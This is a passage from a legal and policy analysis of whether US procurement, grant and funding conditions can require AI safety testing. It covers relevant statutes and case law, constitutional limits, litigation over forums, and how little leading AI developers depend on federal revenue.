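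| Purchasing law on specifications, 41 U.S.C. 3306 | An agency may add restrictive conditions only where its own needs make them "necessary", or where another law allows them | Tests suited to the agency's planned use | One test for every purchase, whatever the use |
| Supply chain security laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Exclusion over a risk that someone may "sabotage" or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" | Refusing a product after finding a security risk | General safety standards for developers |
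| FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, 44 U.S.C. 3608 | A "standardized, reusable approach to security assessment and authorization" for cloud products | Outside security assessment of a model that agencies use through the cloud | Tests for harm unrelated to information security |
| Advancing American AI Act of 2022, section 7224 | AI contracts must consider protection against "misuse, unauthorized alteration, degradation, or rendering inoperable" | Clauses on privacy, data and the security of a purchased AI system | A ban on training or releasing other models |
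| National Science Foundation Act, 42 U.S.C. 1870(c) | The foundation may fund activities it "deems necessary to carry out the purposes" of the Act | Safety terms for a model developed with a research grant | Terms for a company's privately funded models |
| CHIPS Act of 2022, 15 U.S.C. 4652 | Assistance "to incentivize investment in facilities and equipment" for semiconductors | Terms connected to a subsidised chip factory | Testing by AI developers that receive no such assistance |

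The Advancing American AI Act comes closest to mentioning AI safety explicitly. It required OMB to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts address privacy, civil rights, data and security. The Act's reference to misuse concerns the security of training data, algorithms and other components, so it would support a requirement to test whether outsiders can tamper with a model the government buys. It would be harder to argue that it covers a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. OMB may add other concerns, but only to ensure appropriate use and to protect privacy and government information.

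A challenger might argue that Congress listed the subjects for AI contracts and left out dangerous capabilities. Bradford made a similar argument about wages, since three other statutes already set minimum pay for some contractors. The Tenth Circuit replied that those statutes set only minimums and did not stop the President from requiring more. A court could uphold a stricter AI test on the same reasoning. Under Grant's approach, however, specific laws are evidence that Congress normally authorises such policies itself.

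FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is a strong precedent for outside assessment. Its statute covers a large category of products and lets agencies reuse one another's assessments. But the statute is about security, so an administration that added broad public-safety tests would have to explain why they belong in the programme. Congress also set the FedRAMP provisions to expire after five years, in December 2027, so a long-term condition would require Congress to renew them.

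The supply chain laws let officials exclude a source after making findings about a risk, but they do not set up a process for writing safety standards. This makes them less suitable for supporting an AI safety condition than their recent use against Anthropic might suggest.

Grant statutes can reach AI research whose results the government never buys. The National Science Foundation could require a laboratory to test any model it trains with the foundation's money. A condition on the laboratory's other models would need further justification. The CHIPS Act mainly supports semiconductor manufacturing, and most of its recipients do not train frontier models. It is more useful as an example of drafting, because Congress included a condition that extends beyond the funded factory. Recipients must agree not to undertake certain major expansions of chip manufacturing in China for ten years.

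### Two sample conditions

Suppose a President ordered agencies to put one of these clauses into their AI contracts:

- **Product condition:** the supplier may deliver a model only if an accredited outside tester has found that it does not give substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- **Company-wide condition:** every frontier model the supplier trains must pass the same test, including models it does not sell to the government, and the supplier may not use or release a model that fails.

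#### Text

Courts that follow *Kahn* or *Bradford* would probably accept the Procurement Act as a basis for the product condition. Courts that agree with Grant or Nelson would ask whether agencies could impose it under their ordinary purchasing powers. Those powers let an agency specify the performance it needs, so the answer would depend on the purchase. An agency that lets a model operate on its own network has a clear reason to ask whether the model can attack computer systems, but one that uses a model to summarise letters has less reason to ask about biological weapons, because the danger is mainly to the public. A cyber-defence unit may want a model that is good at finding weaknesses, which the condition would stop it from buying.

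A uniform product condition would therefore repeat a fault that Grant found in the contractor mandate, which applied no matter what the agency was buying. The President could avoid much of this problem by telling agencies to choose tests based on how they plan to use the model. That approach would be legally safer but would leave some dangerous capabilities untested.

The company-wide condition has a more basic problem. Agencies can describe the product they need, but no purchasing provision in the table lets them decide which other models a supplier may train, use or release. Under Grant's and Nelson's readings, the clause would probably fail for this reason.

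#### Past practice

The government can defend an outside test of a model it buys by pointing to its security assessments of cloud services. Tests for biological or cyber capabilities are newer, but they also examine a product before an agency uses it. The closest precedent for the company-wide condition is the wage and price programme in *Kahn*, which covered companies' general pay and prices rather than federal work alone, but control over a developer's unreleased models would go much further.

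#### Nexus

The product condition has a direct nexus when the test addresses a risk in the agency's own work. The link weakens when the test addresses harm that other users might cause. An administration could reply that quality includes safety, and that the government should not pay for a product that endangers the public. A court using the lenient test might accept that argument.

To defend the company-wide condition, the government could argue that a developer uses its internal models to write code for the product it sells, and that an accident with an internal model might interrupt supply. Both points are plausible, but a supplier's debts, hiring or choice of other customers could also interrupt supply, so the argument has no obvious limit. The lack of a limit was Judge Engelhardt's main objection to the contractor mandate. The government would have a better case if the condition covered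 only internal models that help to build or run the purchased product.

#### Major questions

The product condition would probably avoid the doctrine. The Tenth and Ninth Circuits both declined to apply it to a wage order that cost $1.7 billion a year, and testing a limited number of purchased models should cost much less. The Tenth Circuit also suggested in a footnote that courts should judge significance by the challenged application rather than the whole policy. A developer would want the court to consider every affected contract, while the government would want it to consider only one purchase.

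The company-wide condition is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Testing might cost little, but the government would be claiming the power to decide which advanced models a company may use or release. For any developer that depends on federal work, this would amount to a licensing system. The claim would be new under a 1949 purchasing law and politically important, so the Fifth Circuit would probably reject it, as would a Supreme Court that followed Roberts's approach. Even the Tenth Circuit might treat the clause as regulation, because it would govern models with no connection to a federal contract.

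#### Procedure

Either clause could also fail because of how the government adopted it. A separate statute, discussed in *Mayes v. Biden*, requires agencies to publish a purchasing policy for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect if the policy would impose significant costs on contractors. Agencies can waive this requirement only when urgent and compelling circumstances make compliance impracticable. The Ninth Circuit faulted the Labor Department for failing to consider alternatives to the $15 wage, even though the President had chosen that figure. An agency setting a pass mark for AI models should therefore explain why it rejected other options, such as setting a lower mark or having results disclosed without requiring a pass.

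### Wording that would repair the gaps

Congress could secure the product condition with one sentence:

*An agency may require that an AI model it acquires has passed independent testing for capabilities that could seriously endanger the public, whether or not the agency's own use would create that danger.*

The last clause matters most because the purchasing law already allows restrictive conditions that another law authorises, so the agency would no longer have to show that it needed the test for its own work. Congress could add an exemption for agencies that need a dangerous capability for defence or research.

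The company-wide condition needs more explicit wording:

*No agency may buy a frontier model from a supplier unless every frontier model the supplier trains, including models it does not sell to the government, has passed tests that the Secretary of Commerce finds necessary for public safety.*

Congress would also have to define a frontier model, say whether a supplier may keep using one that fails a test, and allow time for retesting. Gorsuch wrote in the tariff case that clear authority does not depend on particular words, and that "tax on imported goods" would have served as well as "tariff". Likewise, a statute need not say "company-wide condition" if it plainly covers models the government does not buy. Limits on duration or scope, like those Roberts found in the tariff laws, would be further evidence that Congress had considered how much power it was delegating.

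Under the phrase "finds necessary for public safety", the secretary could change the tests as models improve, just as CMS used the Medicare wording to respond to a new disease. A developer could object that the phrase gives the secretary too much legislative power, but that challenge would probably fail under current law. As the Tenth Circuit noted in *Bradford*, the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and has allowed Congress to delegate the setting of air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

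## Constitutional limits on what a condition may demand

Congress could close the gaps in the purchasing statutes with a new law, but that law would still have to comply with the Constitution. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it never had to offer the benefit. Most of the cases concern freedom of speech, and they depend largely on whether a condition governs the activity the government pays for or the recipient's other activities. States have some extra protection because they are governments themselves.

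### Inside and outside the funded programme

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned federal grants to family planning clinics. Rules from 1988 barred staff on a funded project from counseling patients about abortion, referring them for one or advocating it. The Supreme Court upheld the rules 5–4, reasoning that the government may pay for one activity and not another, and that clinics could still discuss abortion using other money if they kept that work physically and financially separate.

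In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc* (2013), the Court struck down a condition that did not allow such separation. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a majority of six. The case involved a law that provided billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. Organisations could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they also had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. They accepted the first condition but not the second, because they thought that staying neutral would help their work in some countries (U.S. Supreme Court, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc*, 2020).

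Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside it. The requirement to oppose prostitution was of the second kind, because an organisation cannot profess that view while spending federal money and claim to be neutral the rest of the time. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), describes the forbidden condition as requiring recipients to affirm a belief that "by its nature cannot be confined" to the funded programme.

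Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, since the government could define almost any programme broadly enough to include the condition. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with Thomas, thought the government should be free to choose partners who share a programme's aims. His argument has some force when the partner speaks for the government, but it would let an agency demand that anyone it pays be loyal to its views.

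The doctrine does not protect everything a recipient does outside the programme. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court unanimously upheld a law that withheld federal funds from a whole university if any part of it, such as its law school, denied military recruiters equal access. It reasoned that Congress could have directly ordered universities to admit the recruiters, so it could make their admission a condition of funding. The law regulated what universities did, and they remained free to criticise the military.

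*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended free speech protection to government contractors. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its governing board, which ended his contract. The Court held that a government may not end a contract to punish a contractor's speech on public matters, though judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer. The government also wins if it would have ended the contract regardless of the speech. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic belongs to this line of cases.

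### Testing, security and what a model may say

The sample product condition, which requires an outside test before a supplier delivers a model, would probably be constitutional. It defines what the government is buying and leaves the developer free to sell an untested model to others. The same is true of a requirement to protect the purchased model from theft.

The company-wide condition is not unconstitutional merely because it reaches well outside the purchase. Under *FAIR*, the question is whether Congress could order every developer to test its models. It probably could, because testing is mainly conduct rather than speech and the AI market crosses state lines. The constitutional objection to company-wide testing is therefore weaker than the objection that existing statutes do not authorise it.

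The ban on releasing a model that fails is more vulnerable. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that it similarly protects publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The government could answer that weights mostly serve to run a model rather than express ideas. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. A ban based on a model's measured ability to help with biological weapons would be easier to defend than one based on the opinions it expresses.

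The constitutionality of terms about what a model may say depends more heavily on whether they cover only the model the agency is buying. An agency can require that the chatbot on its own website not recommend political candidates, because the agency is choosing what its own tool says. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" likewise sets standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality for the language models that agencies buy. A clause that required the developer's public chatbot to meet the same standards would use federal money to control speech outside the programme.

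A product condition on output could have a similar effect, because developers often sell the same trained model to everyone. In *Rust*, a clinic could keep its other work separate. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to build a separate government version or give the same model different instructions. If neither would satisfy the condition, the developer could argue that the government is in effect controlling the public version's output.

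A clause could also try to control what the company itself says. A clause requiring suppliers to declare publicly that advanced AI threatens humanity, or that it does not, would have the same fault as the policy on prostitution. Reporting test results to the agency is different, because the developer supplies facts about its product and can still say what it likes about AI.

### The diversity certification

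Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed on 21 January 2025, is the main current test of these rules. It requires agencies to include two terms in every contract and grant award. The recipient must agree that its compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to the government's decision to pay. It must also certify that it does not operate "any programs promoting DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that violate anti-discrimination law. The second term covers all the recipient's programmes, even those that receive no federal money, so it works like a company-wide condition.

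The first term ties the certification to the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements made to obtain federal money. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns that a recipient could owe triple damages for a wrong certification. The order does not define which diversity programmes are illegal.

Two courts have disagreed about whether the certification restricts speech. In April 2025 Judge Matthew Kennelly in Chicago barred the Labor Department from enforcing it, ruling for Chicago Women in Trades, a non-profit that helps women enter skilled trades. Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades* quotes his reasoning that people may advocate breaking the law unless their words amount to incitement. On this view, "promoting" illegal diversity programmes could include protected speech.

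The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and neighbouring states, reached the opposite result on 6 February 2026 in a case brought by the city of Baltimore and two academic associations. In his opinion, which appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), Chief Judge Albert Diaz agreed that the groups could sue, because they had to choose between changing their programmes, certifying and risking a penalty, and giving up federal money. But he concluded that the certification requires recipients only to obey existing law, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to operate an illegal programme.

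Diaz wrote that the reference to "any programs" gave the court "some pause, but not enough". The groups had challenged the provision on its face, so they had to show that a substantial number of its applications were unconstitutional. Their evidence that officials regarded nearly all diversity work as illegal did not count, because that view was not in the provision's text. If an agency misread the law, a recipient could challenge that reading when the agency enforced it.

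The Fourth Circuit's reading fits the text better, because the programme itself has to violate the law. But Kennelly's concern is more realistic about how recipients behave. An organisation that does not know which programmes the government considers illegal, and risks triple damages if it guesses wrong, will probably drop some lawful ones too.

The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal from Kennelly's order on 30 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Pressed on ‘Illegal’ DEI Initiatives at Seventh Circuit* (2026), Judge Ilana Rovner asked which diversity activities were still lawful, "if any". National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026) reported that the judges pressed the government hardest, and that it still had not defined the boundary between lawful and unlawful activities. The panel was also concerned about how many recipients the order protected, according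 to Ogletree Deakins. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump* still listed the case as ongoing in its July docket update.

A later executive order requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". A federal judge in Maryland refused to block it, finding that the challengers had not shown a likely free speech violation, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. Law360's *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute* reported that nineteen states and Washington, D.C. have asked a Maryland court to set aside the steps agencies took to implement the order.

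If other courts follow the Fourth Circuit, an AI clause could cover a whole company as long as it only required the company to certify that it obeys existing law, such as export controls on advanced technology. That reasoning would not support a clause that created a new duty to test every model, so the government would have to rely on *FAIR* to defend one.

The Fourth Circuit also rejected a challenge to an instruction that agencies end "equity-related" grants, a term the President had not defined. The court relied on *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), in which the Supreme Court tolerated vague standards when the government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign". An agency awarding AI research grants could therefore probably favour "safe" or "trustworthy" systems without defining those words as precisely as a regulator would. A court might expect more precision in a certification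 with False Claims Act penalties, because it is closer to regulation.

### When the recipient is a state

Three further limits apply when the federal government attaches conditions to money for states:

- **Clear notice.** In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Court compared a federal grant to a contract. A state cannot knowingly accept a condition that Congress has not stated unambiguously.
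- **Relation to the programme.** In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, because the drinking age affected road safety.
- **No coercion.** In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money if they refused to expand the programme. That money was more than 10% of an average state's budget.

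The ban on coercion rests on the states' independence from the federal government, so a private company cannot invoke it. Even a developer that would go bankrupt without its federal contracts would have no similar defence. The Court has, however, applied the notice rule to private recipients when deciding what damages they owe, most recently in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022).

All three limits bear on President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws. The order places a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, rewrote the programme's rules, which left about $21 billion that states had not committed to construction.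 The order directs NTIA to deny "non-deployment funds", money for uses other than building networks, to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also tells all agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.

*The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) argues that the broadband condition is probably unlawful. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, but his argument relies mainly on the statute. Congress fixed each state's share by formula and let NTIA check whether the state's proposed spending was in the public interest. The statute never mentions AI, and the uses it permits concern connections, mapping and helping people get online.

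The order suggests that AI applications increase demand for fast networks, so state laws that burden AI make those networks less valuable. McGrail replies that the same reasoning would let NTIA punish a state for its cryptocurrency laws, because cryptocurrency applications also use the internet. McGrail's argument resembles Judge Engelhardt's objection to the contractor mandate and is just as strong here.

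McGrail expects the constitutional limits to matter less than the statute. If the statute clearly let the agency set AI conditions, states would have had notice of them. A court that accepted the link between AI and broadband when interpreting the statute would probably accept it under *Dole* too. The coercion argument is weak because the amounts are small. West Virginia, among the most exposed states, stands to lose about 2.8% of one year's budget, far below the share at stake in *Sebelius*.

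A condition can influence states before any court rules on it. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) considers the order's funding threat the part most likely to affect state AI legislation. It cites an argument that small, rural states need the broadband money, whereas California and New York could give it up and keep their laws. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

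The agency has been slow to apply the condition. The order gave it 90 days to issue a policy notice (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*). In June 2026 its head, Arielle Roth, told Congress that guidance on the delayed money would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). The notice issued in early September allowed more construction but left non-deployment spending to separate guidance (StateScoop, *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*). At the end of September, six senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Until the agency issues it, states cannot know what the money may pay for or which AI laws would disqualify them.

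A dispute over other conditions in the same programme suggests that even a rich state may find the money hard to refuse. Consumer advocates urged California to turn down $1.4 billion because they feared the terms would nullify its law on net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state took the money in November and said it still wanted to enforce the law. Neenan (2026) reported two days later, in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, that a letter from the state's utilities regulator had not changed the federal agency's position. A state that accepts money while disputing the terms may have to defend its law after it has started to rely on the funds.

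### Which court hears the case

A recipient with a good legal argument also needs a court that can act before the money runs out. Federal district courts can order an agency to stop enforcing an unlawful policy. But the Tucker Act sends most claims based on a contract with the government to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant.

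Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 moved many disputes over cancelled grants towards the Court of Federal Claims. In *Department of Education v. California*, a district judge had ordered the government to keep paying teacher-training grants. The Supreme Court suspended that order in April by 5 votes to 4, because the majority thought the judge was probably enforcing a contractual duty to pay. It also thought the recipients could recover the money later if they won.

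The second order, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, involved roughly $783 million in research grants, many of which the government had linked to diversity or gender identity. Four justices would have left the whole case in the district court, and four would have suspended the district judge's ruling in full. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote. She thought that the district court could review the agency's guidance on which research to fund, but that challenges to the grant terminations belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

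Under Barrett's approach, a university could persuade one court that a policy was unlawful and still have to sue in another to be paid for a grant cancelled under that policy. It may also have to bring the suits one after the other, because a separate statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while another court has a case based on substantially the same facts. A payment two years later is of limited help to a laboratory that has already dismissed its staff. Judges on the claims court have also disagreed about whether every grant counts as a contract, so some recipients may struggle to get a hearing there.

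Free speech claims are the main way to stay in a district court. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear them because the First Amendment does not itself entitle anyone to payment. When two organisations challenged the loss of education grants, a federal court in Illinois sent the grant dispute to the claims court but found that it could probably still hear their First Amendment claims, according to Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight*. Claims that stay in district court can still fail. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reported that appeals judges doubted whether cuts to an Illinois non-profit's education grants discriminated against its views.

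A district court's order may also protect fewer recipients than it once did. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges not to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. In *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump* (2025), Judge Kennelly of the Northern District of Illinois still kept his order's protection for other recipients because, he explained, the plaintiff needed it for complete relief. If the Seventh Circuit disagrees, each organisation may have to bring its own case.

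Under the BEAD statute, states that challenge the broadband condition must do so in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold the agency's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. McGrail thinks states could argue that this restriction does not cover decisions outside the agency's powers, but he notes that the Supreme Court has recently read that kind of exception narrowly. Courts are more reluctant to let a statute block constitutional claims, so the limits in *Pennhurst* and *Dole* could matter more if a court refused to consider the statutory argument.

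For an AI developer, the best time to sue is usually before it accepts the clause. It could sue in a district court, as the challengers to the contractor mandate did, or file a bid protest, which challenges the terms or award of a federal contract. The Court of Federal Claims can issue injunctions in bid protests. But a free speech challenge this early could fail for the reason Diaz gave, that the clause has many lawful applications. If the developer waits until the agency ends its contract, it may be able to seek only money. A company that cannot wait for a ruling may accept a condition it could have defeated in court.

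## How much AI developers depend on federal money

A condition on federal money works only if the recipient would rather comply than lose the money. In 2022 few hospitals could afford to leave Medicare. The leading AI developers could give up federal money much more easily, because the federal agreements they are known to hold bring in a tiny part of their revenue. The government has more influence over them when it can also threaten their sales to other customers or something else they need.

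### The share of revenue at stake

Medicare pays for about a quarter of all hospital care in the United States and Medicaid for a little under a fifth, according to CMS's national health accounts. Together they provide more than 40% of an average hospital's income from patients and around half of the income of nursing homes, where Medicaid is the main payer for about six in ten residents. States fund part of Medicaid, but a facility that CMS excluded would lose the state share too. Many hospitals run on margins of a few per cent, so most could not survive such a loss.

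The best-documented federal sales by AI developers are the Pentagon's 2025 awards of up to $200 million each to four leading companies. Anthropic describes that sum as the ceiling of a two-year agreement, so its award was worth an average of at most $100 million a year, and the Pentagon did not have to spend any of it.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The calculation is:

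$100 million ÷ $81 billion = 0.12%

A run rate can overstate what a company will earn, but using Anthropic's actual sales gives nearly the same percentage. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $67.2 billion, of which $100 million is 0.15%.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October. It was about the same at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025.

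xAI is the exception, because it now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. About one-fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The revenue figure includes xAI and the social network X.

| Organisation | Federal money counted | Share of revenue |
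|---|---|---|
| Average hospital | Medicare and Medicaid | More than 40% |
| Average nursing home | Medicare and Medicaid | About 50% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | All US government sales | About 20% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Pentagon AI agreement, at most $100 million a year | 0.5% |
| OpenAI | Pentagon AI agreement, at most $100 million a year | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | Pentagon AI agreement, at most $100 million a year | 0.12% |
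| Alphabet (Google) | Pentagon AI agreement, at most $100 million a year | 0.025% |

The percentages for the Pentagon agreements understate total federal sales, because developers also sell to civilian agencies and reach government users through cloud providers and integrators. But hospitals depend on federal money so much more than developers do that this makes little difference. Even if Anthropic's federal sales had been ten times the Pentagon ceiling, they would have been 1.2% of its October run rate.

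The share was larger when the Pentagon made the awards. Anthropic put its run rate at more than $5 billion in August 2025, so $100 million was then at most 2% of its revenue. By February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms, its run rate was about $14 billion and the share had fallen to 0.7%. A developer might therefore think a safety condition is worth accepting when it signs but not a year later, even if the government is spending the same amount.

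SpaceX has much more to lose, with federal sales of about $3.9 billion in 2025, mostly for rockets and satellites. An administration could in theory threaten those sales to make xAI accept an AI clause, but it would struggle to show a nexus between a rocket launch and the testing of a chatbot. The government also depends on SpaceX for many of its launches. The federal share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 25.2% in 2023 to 20.9% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). SpaceX has warned investors that it might prioritise its plans for orbital data centres over new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

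### What the one-dollar deals suggest

In August and September 2025, GSA announced a series of government-wide agreements for AI tools at almost no cost. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each federal agency for $1 for a year, so it would have collected several hundred dollars if several hundred agencies had accepted. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents.

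The companies probably made these offers to get officials used to their products before agencies signed larger contracts at normal prices, and clearly not for the immediate revenue. A government customer can also reassure banks, hospitals and other cautious buyers.

Threatening to cancel a one-dollar deal gives an agency little leverage, because the developer would lose almost no income. A developer that earns nothing from a product also has little reason to pay for extra tests of it. But a company that gives its product away must expect to gain something, and an agency can withhold that too. GSA could, for example, offer a place in its next government-wide agreement only to developers that share their test results. It would lose this leverage once officials relied on a particular model, because it would find that model harder to leave out.

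### When a firm complies

A firm that cares only about money will accept a condition if complying costs less than refusing. In symbols, it complies when

*C* < *m* × (*F* + *R*)

where *C* is the yearly cost of complying, *F* is the federal sales it would lose by refusing, and *R* is the related sales it would lose, for example to contractors that could no longer use its model. The firm also saves the cost of serving the customers it loses, so *m* is the part of each dollar of sales that remains after that cost.

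The two sample conditions from the discussion of statutes give very different results for an imaginary developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and $100 million in federal sales. The developer is assumed to keep 50 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. The compliance costs below are also assumed because no developer has had to meet either condition.

Suppose that a product condition requires outside testing of several versions of the purchased model, which costs $5 million a year. Refusing would cost the developer half of $100 million, or $50 million, so it would comply, even if testing cost eight times as much.

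Suppose a company-wide condition requires the developer to test every frontier model it trains, which costs $20 million a year. The tests also delay new models, so the developer loses $500 million in sales (1% of its annual revenue) to faster competitors, or $250 million after costs. Complying would therefore cost $270 million, while refusing would cost $50 million, so the developer gives up the federal sales.

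Most of the cost in the second example comes from delay, so a government that wanted developers to accept company-wide testing could achieve more by making the tests quick than by paying for them. If the tests caused no delay, the developer would accept the $20 million cost.

The developer would accept the company-wide condition if refusing also meant an expected loss of more than $440 million a year in related sales, which is less than 1% of its revenue. The expected loss allows for the chance that the government would not carry out its threat or that a court would stop it. For example, a one-in-five chance of losing $2 billion a year is an expected loss of $400 million, slightly too little to change the decision.

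The rule leaves out motives other than money. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would have cost Anthropic little to implement, yet the company refused it. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Even $10 billion over five years would be far more than the agreement was worth. Anthropic may have doubted that the government would win in court, or worried about losing staff and customers if it gave in. Its leaders also said they objected to the uses themselves. A developer might resist a safety requirement less strongly, since it would probably object mainly to the cost.

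### Leverage beyond direct sales

#### Contractors that use the model

Much of the damage from Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk occurred outside the government. At a March 2026 hearing, the company's lawyer said that at least 100 customers, including drug companies and financial technology firms, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*. Microsoft told the court that without a temporary order against the designation, technology companies would have to change their products and contracts immediately. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

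A drug company with no defence work had no legal duty to drop Claude, but some customers probably wanted to avoid trouble with the government, or might have wanted defence contracts later. The threat of exclusion can therefore influence a developer well beyond the contracts the law covers. Tillipman warned in Washington Technology that companies afraid to negotiate will not push back against inadequate terms the government proposes, even if better terms would protect the government too.

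But Anthropic kept growing after the designation. Its revenue passed $30 billion, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*, and its run rate has more than doubled since then. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but a leading developer was still able to refuse a federal demand and prosper. A smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors would have found refusal much harder.

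An agency also cannot use this threat to enforce every contract term. Even under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 law, a developer's refusal to pay for an audit would be hard to describe as manipulation of a product.

#### Cloud providers

Developers rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also sell cloud services to the government. A federal contract could require these providers to host only models that had passed a safety test. This condition would affect even developers with no federal customers.

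However, the providers would make the same calculation. Those four companies share a Pentagon cloud contract, awarded in December 2022, with a ceiling of $9 billion over about five years, or less than $2 billion a year for all four. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to EconoTimes' report on the company's filing, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year.

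Anthropic divides that spending among several suppliers, and the cloud companies have other federal contracts too. Even so, a provider could lose more by turning away a large developer than by giving up the Pentagon contract. It would be more likely to accept a condition that covers only the separate cloud services it runs for government customers. Cloud contracts are therefore a practical way to apply one test to many models that agencies use, but they would give the government little control over what developers do elsewhere.

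#### Security clearances

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and many of its staff need personal clearances. Officials can make good security a condition of granting or keeping these clearances. This gives the government strong leverage over classified projects, but none over a developer's ordinary business.

Slow vetting also makes it harder for an agency to carry out a threat to change supplier. A new competitor might have to wait 18 months, as Anthropic did. In March, insiders told Axios that Claude was far better for warfare than its rivals, which could need months to come close.

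#### Land, power and computing

On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered federal land for large AI data centres. The Defense and Energy Departments were each to choose at least three sites and lease them to private companies. The companies would have had to pay the full cost of building and running the centres, supply enough new clean power to match their electricity use, and buy a suitable share of American-made chips. The order also called for security standards at the sites and evaluations of how models developed there could affect national security.

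This was an attempt to use developers' need for land, permits and grid connections, which was greater than their need for federal sales. A large data centre requires all three, and a delay in any of them can hold up a new model. The terms would have covered models developed at the sites, including models the government never bought. But a developer that disliked the terms could have built on private land, so the offer had to save enough time or money to make the terms worth accepting.

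President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 through a new order on data centre permits. The new order still made federal land available, but without Biden's conditions, and the Energy Department named four sites the next day. Biden's order had lasted six months, which was too short to show whether developers would have accepted its terms in a working data centre.

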